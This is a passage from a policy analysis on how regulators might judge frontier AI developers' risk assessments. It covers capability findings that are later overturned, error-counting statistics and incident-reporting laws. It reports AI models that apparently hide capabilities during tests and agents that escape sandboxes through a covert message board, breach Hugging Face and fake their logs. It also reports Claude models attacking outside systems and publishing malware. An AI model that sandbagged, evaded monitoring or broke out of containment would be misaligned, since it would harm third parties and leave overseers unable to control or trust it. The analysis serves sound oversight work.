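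This reasoning also counts against a formal permission, although the authors do not make that argument. To grant a permission, a regulator has to say what a competent assessor does. If nobody knows yet which tests predict real harm, the regulator will probably copy what the biggest companies do now, and a developer with a better method might have to ask for an exception. With disclosure alone, developers can try different methods while outsiders see which ones work.

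The claim that the evidence is too thin has become weaker since 2025. The Carnegie report itself says that once-hypothetical risks are now serious and documented, and mentions models that exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization. But a regulator can know that a danger is real without knowing which test would have caught it, so the argument is still fairly good against detailed testing rules. It is much less convincing as a reason not to let outsiders check the results, because those checks would produce the missing evidence.

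Some of the people who shaped this position now work for AI developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report and helped write the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. According to the Carnegie report, both finished their work on it before moving. Developers stand to gain from a policy of trusting them first, though these ties don't make the argument wrong.

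"Trust but verify" also leaves open how much to verify. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) applied the phrase to SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits. SB 53 has no such requirement. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that an earlier version would have required audits for some systems, but that this provision was removed before the bill passed.

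### When a published assessment proves wrong

A developer might publish an assessment concluding that its model gives attackers little help, and an outside researcher might then show that it gives them a lot. California's attorney general could sue if the developer had ignored its own framework or misled the public, but a developer that followed a weak framework and made an honest mistake would probably have broken no rule. Either way, the state would receive the developer's next assessment on the same terms as before.

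ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes the harsher criticism that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk, even if the company itself finds that a model on sale poses one. This is right about the statute but slightly overstated in practice, because a company that promises in its framework to respond to such risks has to keep the promise. However, the company can change the promise, and according to Singer and Phillips-Robins, it then has 30 days to publish the new framework and its reasons for the change.

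Disclosure still makes a difference, because without a published assessment the researcher would have nothing to contradict. Customers can read the correction, and lawyers can use it if the model causes harm. Over several years, the published assessments would also show which developers are usually right, which a regulator would want to know before it stops relying on one of them. But somebody has to keep that record and act on it, and California's law gives no official the job of deciding when a developer has been wrong too often.

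Enforcement has the same gap. ARI points out that without systematic checks, the state will have to learn of violations from the press, whistleblowers or the attorney general's own suspicions. These can act as triggers, but nobody has to respond by a set date, and an official who does respond will be taking on some of the richest companies in the state. Both conditions strongly favor forbearance.

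California may be about to add more verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes a new law, SB 813, that creates state-approved verifiers but does not require developers to use them. In September, Newsom told state agencies to recommend by November 16 how to handle compulsory verification and auditors embedded in the companies. An embedded auditor would probably notice a bad assessment long before a newspaper did. The state would then have to decide whether the auditor's objection is only recorded, starts an examination, or stops the developer's conclusion from counting.

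## Capabilities found after release that the developer had judged absent

When someone discovers a capability that the developer had ruled out, the developer may have tested carelessly, or people may have since learned to get more out of the model. A wrong assessment seems the easiest ground for revocation to write into law, but a rule that ignored this difference would eventually apply to every developer that makes specific claims.

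### How a developer concludes that a capability is absent

To judge a capability absent, a developer first needs a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a group that tests frontier models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve companies' policies. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological and chemical capability is fairly typical. A model crosses it if it gives a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 would provide.

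The developer can't test this directly, because it would be too dangerous to let a novice try to build a weapon. It instead uses substitutes such as exam questions, computer exercises, harmless laboratory work and experts' opinions of the model's output. If the model does badly on these, the developer concludes that it is below the threshold. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) sets out the premise behind this conclusion, that a model that does not show a capability in tests probably cannot cause harm with it. The premise is reasonable if the tests are hard and the testers persistent, though failed attempts can never prove it.

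A finding also applies only to certain users. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a model may help design an experiment without supplying the materials for it. The same model can therefore add very different amounts of risk depending on whether the user is a novice, a trained expert or a state weapons program. A developer's finding that its model gave novices little help could still be correct even if a well-equipped laboratory later got a lot of help from the model.

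Outsiders often cannot tell exactly what a developer found. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber capabilities but did not share the results. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, which covered eight developers, found that models quickly reach top scores on the public biology tests and that the other tests are often too opaque to judge, perhaps because developers don't want to spread dangerous information. If developers could lose permission to assess their own risks when their findings are overturned, they would have another reason to publish little.

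### Four ways a finding can turn out wrong

Sometimes the tests were too weak. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, describes a test in which Anthropic compared its model with people on a task involving RNA sequences. The people had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and up to one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), which would cost a customer about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They weren't certain that this held the model back, but models often do better on hard problems with more tokens, and Anthropic could easily have afforded them. If such a cheap improvement to a test would have revealed a dangerous ability, missing that ability should count against the developer.

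Developers also test one version of a model and assume the result holds for another. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company did not rerun a set of safety evaluations for a setting that uses extra computing power on parallel attempts, and that it considered the results for the ordinary setting strong proxies. That may be fine for checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, but it would be riskier for measuring what the model can do, because customers pay for the extra computing power to get better answers.

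In other cases, a researcher later finds a better way to prompt the model, and an ability appears that nobody could have brought out at the time of release. This should not count against the developer unless it already knew of the method or could easily have worked it out. But the developer has to retest the model as new techniques become public. If a technique becomes public in April and the developer is still citing its March result in September without having retested, the developer is at fault.

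Users can also give a model tools or train it further. Whether the developer should have expected this depends mostly on what it let users do. Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, changes that call for a new risk assessment include releasing a model's weights and enabling a new kind of fine-tuning (further training by users). This seems right, since a developer that releases the weights should assume that somebody will train the refusals out of the model. A developer that keeps the weights private has less to anticipate, but it should still test the model with the kinds of software its customers already use.

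Capabilities are hardest to detect when a model conceals them. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might deliberately underperform on the test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often tell the difference, even when it did not say so. A model that recognizes a test will not necessarily underperform on it. For a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported "observed covert capabilities" but said they did not make it less confident in its assessment than it had been for earlier models.

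A developer is at fault if it ignored signs that its model was concealing a capability. If there were no signs, it is hard to blame the developer, but the discovery would still cast doubt on every finding that the model lacked a capability, even those from very careful tests. The supervisor would have good reason to stop relying on those findings. Revocation depends on whether the developer's next finding deserves trust, which can be in doubt even when the developer did nothing wrong.

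### Could the developer have found it at the time?

A missed capability should count against the developer if a competent team could have found it with the methods and effort available when the developer judged it absent. Otherwise, the developer was wrong, but its reasoning may have been sound.

The FRONTIER Act applies a similar idea to false statements. It bans developers from knowingly misstating risk assessments, but exempts statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and made in good faith. The exemption only protects the developer from a penalty, and would not require the government to trust the developer's next assessment. But whether a statement was reasonable under the circumstances is close to the right test for both penalizing a developer and trusting it again.

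It is difficult to decide how much testing effort to expect from a developer. A testing team might have a few weeks with a model, while millions of customers will have months or years, which no developer can match. But a developer can do things that most customers can't, such as turning off the safeguards or training a copy of the model to cooperate with testers. A reasonable standard would expect the developer to use the tools its customers already had, but not techniques that nobody had invented yet. METR found that only seven of the twelve companies' policies addressed how to bring out a model's full capabilities, so most of this standard would have to come from the regulator.

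Once someone has published a prompt that reveals a capability, the prompt seems obvious, and the developer looks worse for missing it than it should. A supervisor could correct for this hindsight bias with a blind retest, giving the original model to a team that had not heard about the discovery. The team would be limited to the tools and budget available at the time, and would look for several capabilities, including some that nobody has ever found in the model. If the team found the disputed capability, the developer probably should have found it too.

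A blind retest needs good records. The FRONTIER Act would make very large developers and their verifiers keep assessment reports and supporting materials for at least five years. The developer would also have to keep the original model and the software it used for testing. Even then, two competent observers could disagree about what budget was reasonable. The regulator could make the test more objective by publishing a minimum level of effort for each kind of risk every year. Disputes would then be mainly about whether the developer had met that minimum.

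### GPT-5's hacking ability

The best-documented case so far involves GPT-5. In its assessment of the model, published on August 7, 2025, OpenAI judged that the GPT-5 models did not meet its threshold for high cyber risk (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025, *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*). On capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, GPT-5's reasoning model did about as well as its predecessor, o3. In simulations of complete cyberattacks, it could not solve any scenario without help.

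De Moor and Ziegler published different results eight days later. Their company, XBOW, sells automated penetration testing, which means trying to break into customers' systems with their permission. They ran GPT-5 in XBOW's existing platform, which gives models custom tools and uses a central coordinator to direct teams of specialized agents. On the company's own benchmark, the success rate rose from 55 percent with a combination of Anthropic and Google models to 79 percent with GPT-5. The typical number of steps to craft an exploit fell from 24 to 17. Against real systems, the GPT-5 agent broke into nearly twice as many targets in the same time.

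In November, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), of Palisade Research, reported that GPT-5 finished 25th in one of the year's hardest capture-the-flag competitions. It beat 93 percent of the human competitors and placed just behind the team ranked third in the world.

OpenAI probably could have found more of this ability before release. XBOW's platform already existed, and for its test on real systems XBOW changed only the model its agent used. OpenAI could have asked XBOW or a similar firm to try the same thing. OpenAI had warned that its results were likely "lower bounds", because better software around the model could substantially improve its performance. The warning was honest and correct, but it shouldn't excuse OpenAI from trying better software, because every developer would then include such a warning.

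Even so, these results do not show that OpenAI was wrong to find that GPT-5 fell below a particular threshold, because neither XBOW nor Palisade tested for that. De Moor and Ziegler wrote that they were not disputing OpenAI's assessment. They also had a product to sell, and their headline comparison was with rival companies' models, while OpenAI had compared GPT-5 with o3. The testing firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on GPT-5, found it smarter than earlier models but still not a dependable tool for attackers. A supervisor could reasonably have told OpenAI to test its next model inside a stronger platform, and otherwise kept accepting its assessments.

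OpenAI reached a different conclusion about later models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability. This judgment was about a new model, so it did not reverse the finding on GPT-5, but it suggests that a regulator shouldn't carry a negative finding over from one model to the next, even within the same series.

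Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rated Fable 5 and Opus 5 as posing very low alignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low after disclosures of incidents. If a law counted every such correction as an error, developers would have a reason to stop correcting themselves. The same problem would arise with corrections to capability assessments, although this rating also concerns what a model tends to do. A correction that a developer makes promptly and on its own should count less against the developer than one that an outsider forces on it.

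### Test scores and real help in biology

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as having High capability in biology and applied the required safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. A developer that does this when it is unsure can't later be found to have wrongly judged the capability absent. The extra safeguards may hinder some legitimate researchers, but the caution is sensible because biology tests are an uncertain guide to how much a model helps in practice.

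Two studies from February 2026 had very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in mid-2025, they worked in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers turned off. The others could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the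 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The models may still have helped. In the AI group, 68.8 percent grew cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, they estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

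The studies' results probably differ in part because a novice at a laboratory bench can't always recognize bad advice. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks. Forty percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph to the model. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to learn by watching somebody do it.

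A developer that cited the laboratory trial as evidence that its model gives novices no meaningful help could easily be wrong, even though the trial was careful. So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues put their chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36 percent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial, itself calls for enough statistical power to detect meaningful effects. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. That skill could matter a lot. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so better instructions for users might produce more help from the same model.

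A developer that relied only on computer tests could make the opposite mistake and judge a model more helpful to novices than it is. A trigger has to compare the developer's claim with evidence about the same kind of task. If a developer claimed that its model could not help novices in a laboratory, a high score on a written test would be a good reason to re-examine the claim but would not disprove it.

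### Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel weapons

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Like Mythos 5, it has fewer safeguards than its public counterpart, Fable. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological risk, but later evidence might overturn that finding. A model crosses CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached the lower threshold, CB-1, meaning they could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

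Anthropic had already expressed doubts about this judgment for earlier models. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September, it held the same judgment about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from demanding research exercises in which experts used the November model. In one exercise, about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate how new its ideas were and was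 poor at judging which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews these reports regularly, agrees that the model has not crossed CB-2. But he complains that Anthropic has not said what higher score would have changed its conclusion, and he doubts that its method will predict a sudden jump in ability. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but worried that it might rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts, with only three commenting on chemical weapons. They found no sign that Anthropic had asked anyone outside the company to check it.

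Suppose that in March 2027 a research group connects Mythos 5.2 to a program that filters out its weak ideas, and experts then rate the model's reports 7 out of 10 for feasibility. If such programs were already common in November 2026, Anthropic should have tried one. If the filter depends on a technique invented in February 2027, the discovery would not count against Anthropic's judgment, but Anthropic would need to reassess the model immediately.

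Anthropic could make such a dispute easier to settle by announcing now which result would change its mind, much as the EU's Code calls for developers to list the conditions under which their safety argument would fail. For example, a feasibility score above 5 could trigger an outside review. The company's openness about its uncertainty is also useful, because a supervisor who knows that a developer has real doubts about a finding can ask for a second opinion before anything goes wrong.

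### How many errors are too many?

One overturned finding is usually weak evidence about a developer, so a law might instead count how many are overturned. Suppose a developer makes 40 negative findings a year, perhaps by testing eight models for five dangerous capabilities each. As an invented example, if a sound testing process gets 2 percent of these findings wrong and an unsound one gets 15 percent wrong, the sound process would average 0.8 errors a year and the unsound one six.

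The sound developer has about a 45 percent chance (0.98 to the 40th power) of getting through a year without an error. A rule that ended reliance after one error would therefore catch this sound developer in 55 percent of years. The table gives the chance that other rules would catch each developer in a given year, first if every error is discovered and then if only 30 percent are.

| Errors needed | Sound developer, all errors found | Unsound developer, all errors found | Sound developer, 30% found | Unsound developer, 30% found |
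| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 55% | Over 99% | 21% | 84% |
| Two | 19% | 99% | 2% | 54% |
| Three | 5% | 95% | Under 1% | 27% |

How well the three-error rule works depends on how many errors come to light. If all of them do, the rule catches the unsound developer in 95 percent of years and the sound one in only about 5 percent. If only 30 percent do, it catches the unsound developer in about 27 percent of years, and would probably miss that developer for at least two years running. A two-error rule would then be better, but the people writing the law wouldn't know what share of errors outsiders were finding.

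The share of errors that outsiders find would also differ between developers. If outsiders found only a tenth of the unsound developer's errors, it would average 0.6 known errors a year. A sound developer that invited enough scrutiny to expose every error would average 0.8, and so would have the worse public record.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which they often won't be. If a developer runs all 40 tests with the same software, one flaw could spoil several findings, and a sound developer could reach three errors through a single mistake. Counting causes instead of findings would avoid this, but somebody would have to decide which errors share a cause, as the UK's AI Security Institute had to do with its 19 unauthorized actions. Ordinary noise in test scores would also add some errors.

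Using a percentage instead of a count would create a different problem. The developer chooses how many findings to make, so it could lower its error rate by adding easy ones, such as a finding that a small, old model cannot design a new pathogen.

The fair test described earlier would remove some of the false alarms. If half of the sound developer's errors were unavoidable at the time and the law excluded them, a one-error rule would flag the sound developer in 33 percent of years instead of 55 percent. That is still far too often for automatic revocation, but it might be acceptable for starting a review, particularly since a one-error rule is the only one in the table that usually catches the unsound developer when most errors stay hidden.

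### When one error is enough

A counting rule treats all errors alike, even though some are far more dangerous than others. Missing a model's ability to write better scam emails is bad, but missing its ability to help design a new pathogen could be catastrophic. If a developer's poor testing first comes to light through an error as serious as the pathogen one, it would be reckless to wait for two more errors before acting.

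A law could apply a one-error rule only to the gravest capabilities. If four of the developer's 40 findings concerned these, and every error came to light, the sound developer would trigger the rule in about 8 percent of years and the unsound one in about 48 percent. The rule would still miss the unsound developer about half the time, so it could only supplement a broader count. But false alarms would be rare enough to tolerate, given the harm a missed failure could do.

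Investigating one error can also reveal far more than counting errors does. The records might show that the developer never ran the test it reported, or that its own testers had warned of the capability and managers overruled them. Either discovery would be strong evidence against the developer's judgment, even if all its other findings had held up so far. The records might instead show that a thorough test missed the capability for a reason nobody could have foreseen.

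The supervisor can act before it knows which of these happened. If a model turns out to have a grave capability that its developer had ruled out, the supervisor can immediately stop relying on all findings the developer reached by the same method and have somebody else repeat the tests. It can still accept the developer's work on unrelated risks. A sound developer would face some delay and the cost of the new tests. If the fair test then clears the developer, the supervisor can accept its findings in that area again once the developer has adopted the method that exposed the capability.

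## Serious incidents

When a model causes harm that its developer had judged unlikely, this seems to be better evidence against the developer than a surprising test score, because nobody has to argue about whether a test resembles real life. Several governments already require developers to report serious incidents, so a supervisor could use those reports as triggers without building a new reporting system. But legislators wrote the rules to learn about dangers, not to find out which companies assess them well. A supervisor could therefore miss some of the most informative incidents and receive reports of others that a good assessment had predicted.

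### What developers have to report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), now the state's frontier AI law, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, have similar lists of four kinds of "critical safety incident". California's law requires actual harm for three of them, while the federal bill requires it for only one.

| Kind of incident | California | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
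| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes a copy | Only if death or bodily injury results | No harm needed |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm needed | Harm needed |
| The developer loses control of the model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | No harm needed |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No harm needed | No harm needed |

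Neither list includes deception during a test designed to bring it out. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that New York and Illinois use California's definition. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. Arnold and Llerena object that if a law covers only mass harm, the government will learn little from the reports that it would not already know.

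In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, it would have 72 hours to tell the Under Secretary, starting when it knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, so it couldn't delay the deadline by waiting for its own investigation to finish. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both texts require the developer to tell law enforcement or, in California, another suitable authority within 24 hours.

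The report must include the date, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Neither text requires the developer to say what its own risk assessment had predicted. The Under Secretary could require this by regulation, and it would take the developer very little effort. Without that information, a supervisor can't tell whether the incident contradicts anything the developer believed.

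### What one incident shows about an assessment

An incident is evidence against a developer's risk assessment only if the assessment had ruled it out or given it a low probability. Suppose a developer writes that its model will probably try to leave its test environment about once a month, and that a second barrier will stop it. The next month the model tries, and the second barrier stops it. The attempt is evidence that the developer understands its model, however alarming it sounds. If the developer had written that the model would almost never try, the same attempt would count against it.

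How much one incident should count depends on three numbers. Suppose a developer's assessment gives a serious event a 1 percent chance of happening in a year, but the real chance is 10 percent if the assessment is unsound. The supervisor initially thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the assessment is unsound, and then the event happens.

Of 1,000 developers in this position, about 100 would have unsound assessments, and 10 of those would have the event within a year. Nine of the 900 with sound assessments would also have it. Since 10 of the 19 developers with the event would have unsound assessments, the event raises the chance that this developer's assessment is unsound from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

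That change is big enough to easily justify a review. The case for revocation is much weaker, since nearly half of the developers caught this way would have done nothing wrong. A supervisor that considered a missed failure far worse than a false alarm might still want to suspend reliance at 53 percent, but a review would help it find out whether the developer had done anything wrong.

The result is also sensitive to the starting numbers. In the table, the chance of the event under an unsound assessment stays at 10 percent, while the other two starting numbers change.

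| Chance the assessment gave the event | Chance the assessment was unsound, before | The same chance, after one event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 1% | 9% |
| 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row, the event doesn't change the chance, because it was equally likely under the assessment and the rival view. In the first row, a second event in another year would raise the chance to about 92 percent, if the two events were independent. But an AI supervisor should not wait for a second event, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash.

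A year without the event is much weaker evidence, lowering the chance of an unsound assessment only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. After one event, it would take about 24 years without another to bring the chance back down to 10 percent. A supervisor that had stopped relying on a developer should therefore not resume just because nothing has gone wrong for a while. It would need better evidence, such as repeated tests by someone other than the developer.

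The calculation requires a probability from the developer, but developers mostly describe risk in words. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions substantially enabling a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible". One reader might take that to mean 1 percent and another 0.01 percent. If the law required a number, developers would be tempted to write 5 percent instead of 1 percent, so that an incident would count less against them. But they would then have to explain why they were releasing a model with a 5 percent chance of a serious accident.

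### How OpenAI handled the warning signs

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep the models off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents escaped the sandboxes between May and July. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they left one another notes that grew into a message board. This helped them reach the internet and break into Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test. An unreleased research model did most of this. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

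OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, the security team starts responding. It later rebuilds the service, which happens to erase the messages, and the evaluations resume |
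| July 8 | Agents set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| July 10–12 | Agents find login details for Hugging Face and break into its systems |
| July 19 | A security alert starts the investigation that uncovers the agents' activity |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports the June alert. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July 5 problem did not know about the message board or see why the agents' messages mattered. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a UN scientific panel similarly found that engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some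 early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The escape shows that OpenAI had overestimated its ability to keep its models isolated. This matters for later assessments, because a developer that tests models with their safeguards turned off relies on isolation to make the test safe. The escape does not show that OpenAI had underestimated the models' hacking skills, since it was running the evaluation to measure them.

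The decisions to keep testing in June and July may matter even more to a supervisor. Any company can build a flawed sandbox, but one that keeps testing after seeing its models on the internet has misjudged evidence it already had. A more charitable reading is that each sign looked like a minor fault to the people who saw it, and nobody saw all of them. That would still be a serious weakness in an assessor, but OpenAI could fix it by changing who hears about such signs.

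Outsiders have not settled which reading is right. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate, but Mission Local reports that they could examine only the period from June 26 to July 13. They also agreed not to look into how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report is useful for understanding the agents' behavior, but a supervisor would mostly need to know how the company behaved. A law that requires a review after such incidents should let the supervisor set the review's scope.

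The incident also did not trigger the reporting rules. At a hearing on August 10, a California emergency services official said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the law arguably did not apply. Nobody had died or been injured, so only the provision on deception could apply. It was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI or simply used every means available, and it was even harder to show that the incident demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR has since found that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which adds to the evidence of deception. Whether the incident demonstrated the required increase in risk is still debatable.

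The EU's AI Act has a different gap. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web points out that this duty begins once a model is on the market, and the main model involved was never put on the market.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the incident as a loss of control, although it does not define that phrase. The deadline is less certain because it depends on when OpenAI knew enough to have to report. If that was when its team saw the agents in late May, the report would have been due about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. If it was only on July 19, the report would have been due on July 22, a day after OpenAI told the public. Lawyers could disagree about when a company knows something that one of its teams has seen. A reporting law could specify whose knowledge counts, such as that of anyone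 responsible for testing or security.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents of unauthorized access to outside systems and announced them on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found some that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January.

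Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

Suppose a law had barred any developer with four such incidents from assessing its own risks. Anthropic would have kept its permission in July and lost it in August, even though the fourth incident had already happened by July and all that had changed was how thoroughly Anthropic had looked. Anthropic could also have reported seven incidents instead of four, because one of the four consisted of four separate runs of the same test against the same target.

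The number of known incidents also depends on who besides the developer is looking for them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported from its own tests of Mythos 5. Mission Local reports that Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website.

A supervisor could make the counts more comparable by having every developer run the same search over its records and letting an outsider repeat part of it. If a company had a clean record but had searched only 2 percent of its transcripts, both facts would then appear together. The counts would still need careful reading, because a developer that runs more hacking tests has more opportunities for something to go wrong.

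The January incident also shows why a clean record deserves less weight than it usually gets, since an absence of known incidents is strong evidence only if somebody has searched for them. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR said that weeks of public use without major incidents made it more confident in its conclusion. By then an early version of the model had already attacked real systems without anyone knowing. The discovery does not overturn METR's conclusion, because METR's reasoning was about public use, while the attack happened in testing and was not a catastrophe.

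Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had been told they had no internet access, an outside partner had left it open by mistake, and Claude seemed to believe its targets were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic thought this explanation was too generous. It now believes the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless about possible harm.

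The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing in its reasoning that nothing was real. Researchers then reran the model from points in the transcript, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The edits made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

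A supervisor that had closed the case in July would have blamed the contractor's mistake and learned little about Anthropic's assessments. The later findings are more relevant to those assessments. Anthropic had not ruled the behavior out, since its earlier reports described milder forms of it, but it admits that its tests before release did not reveal anything this severe. In a recreation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well the recreation predicts behavior outside a simulation.

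The incidents are therefore decent evidence that Anthropic's tests could not measure how bad a known problem was. They are weaker evidence about its honesty or willingness to correct itself. Both look fairly good here, since Anthropic published the fourth incident and withdrew an explanation that was more favorable to itself. A supervisor might reasonably stop relying on Anthropic's findings about reckless behavior until it had better tests, but keep relying on its tests for biological weapons.

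### Would triggers discourage reporting?

Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts though no law required it, and OpenAI voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face attack. California's attorney general then announced an investigation of OpenAI, Alabama's sent it a subpoena, and 15 states told it to preserve its documents. Arnold and Llerena warn that when reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that do not. If a developer could also lose permission to assess its own risks because of an incident, other companies might decide not to search for incidents.

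Aviation regulators have faced this problem for decades. In the United States, NASA runs a confidential reporting system for the FAA and removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within 10 days generally avoids a fine or a suspended license, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1976.

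Denmark offers more direct evidence that protection matters. In 2001 it passed a law that shielded aviation staff who reported incidents promptly and made it an offense not to report. Reports from Danish air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law added a protection and a penalty together, the increase does not show how much each contributed, and many of the new reports probably described minor events. But the old figure of 15 was very likely far below the true number of incidents.

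The comparison with AI is imperfect. A pilot's report usually helps the regulator fix a confusing runway or procedure, and the regulator can learn from it without deciding whether to trust that pilot again. After an incident at a frontier developer, the supervisor does have to decide whether to trust the developer again. It can promise not to fine a company for an incident the company reports, but it can't sensibly promise to ignore the incident when making that decision.

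The best way to discourage developers from hiding incidents is to penalize concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. Suppose that reporting an incident leads to a review that delays the developer's next model by two months, while a developer caught hiding one loses its permission and has its models delayed by 18 months in total. Reporting is then the better choice if the developer thinks it has more than a one in nine chance of getting caught. If the developer also lost its permission for a reported incident, hiding it would be the better choice unless the developer was certain to get caught. Automatically revoking permission after an incident would therefore leave the supervisor with little additional penalty for hiding one.

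Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan would also protect truthful disclosure. The FRONTIER Act would penalize developers for each day they fail to report an incident, but it has no matching protection for those that report. Hiding an incident for six months could cost a developer about $180 million in penalties, which may be less than the cost of delaying a major model.

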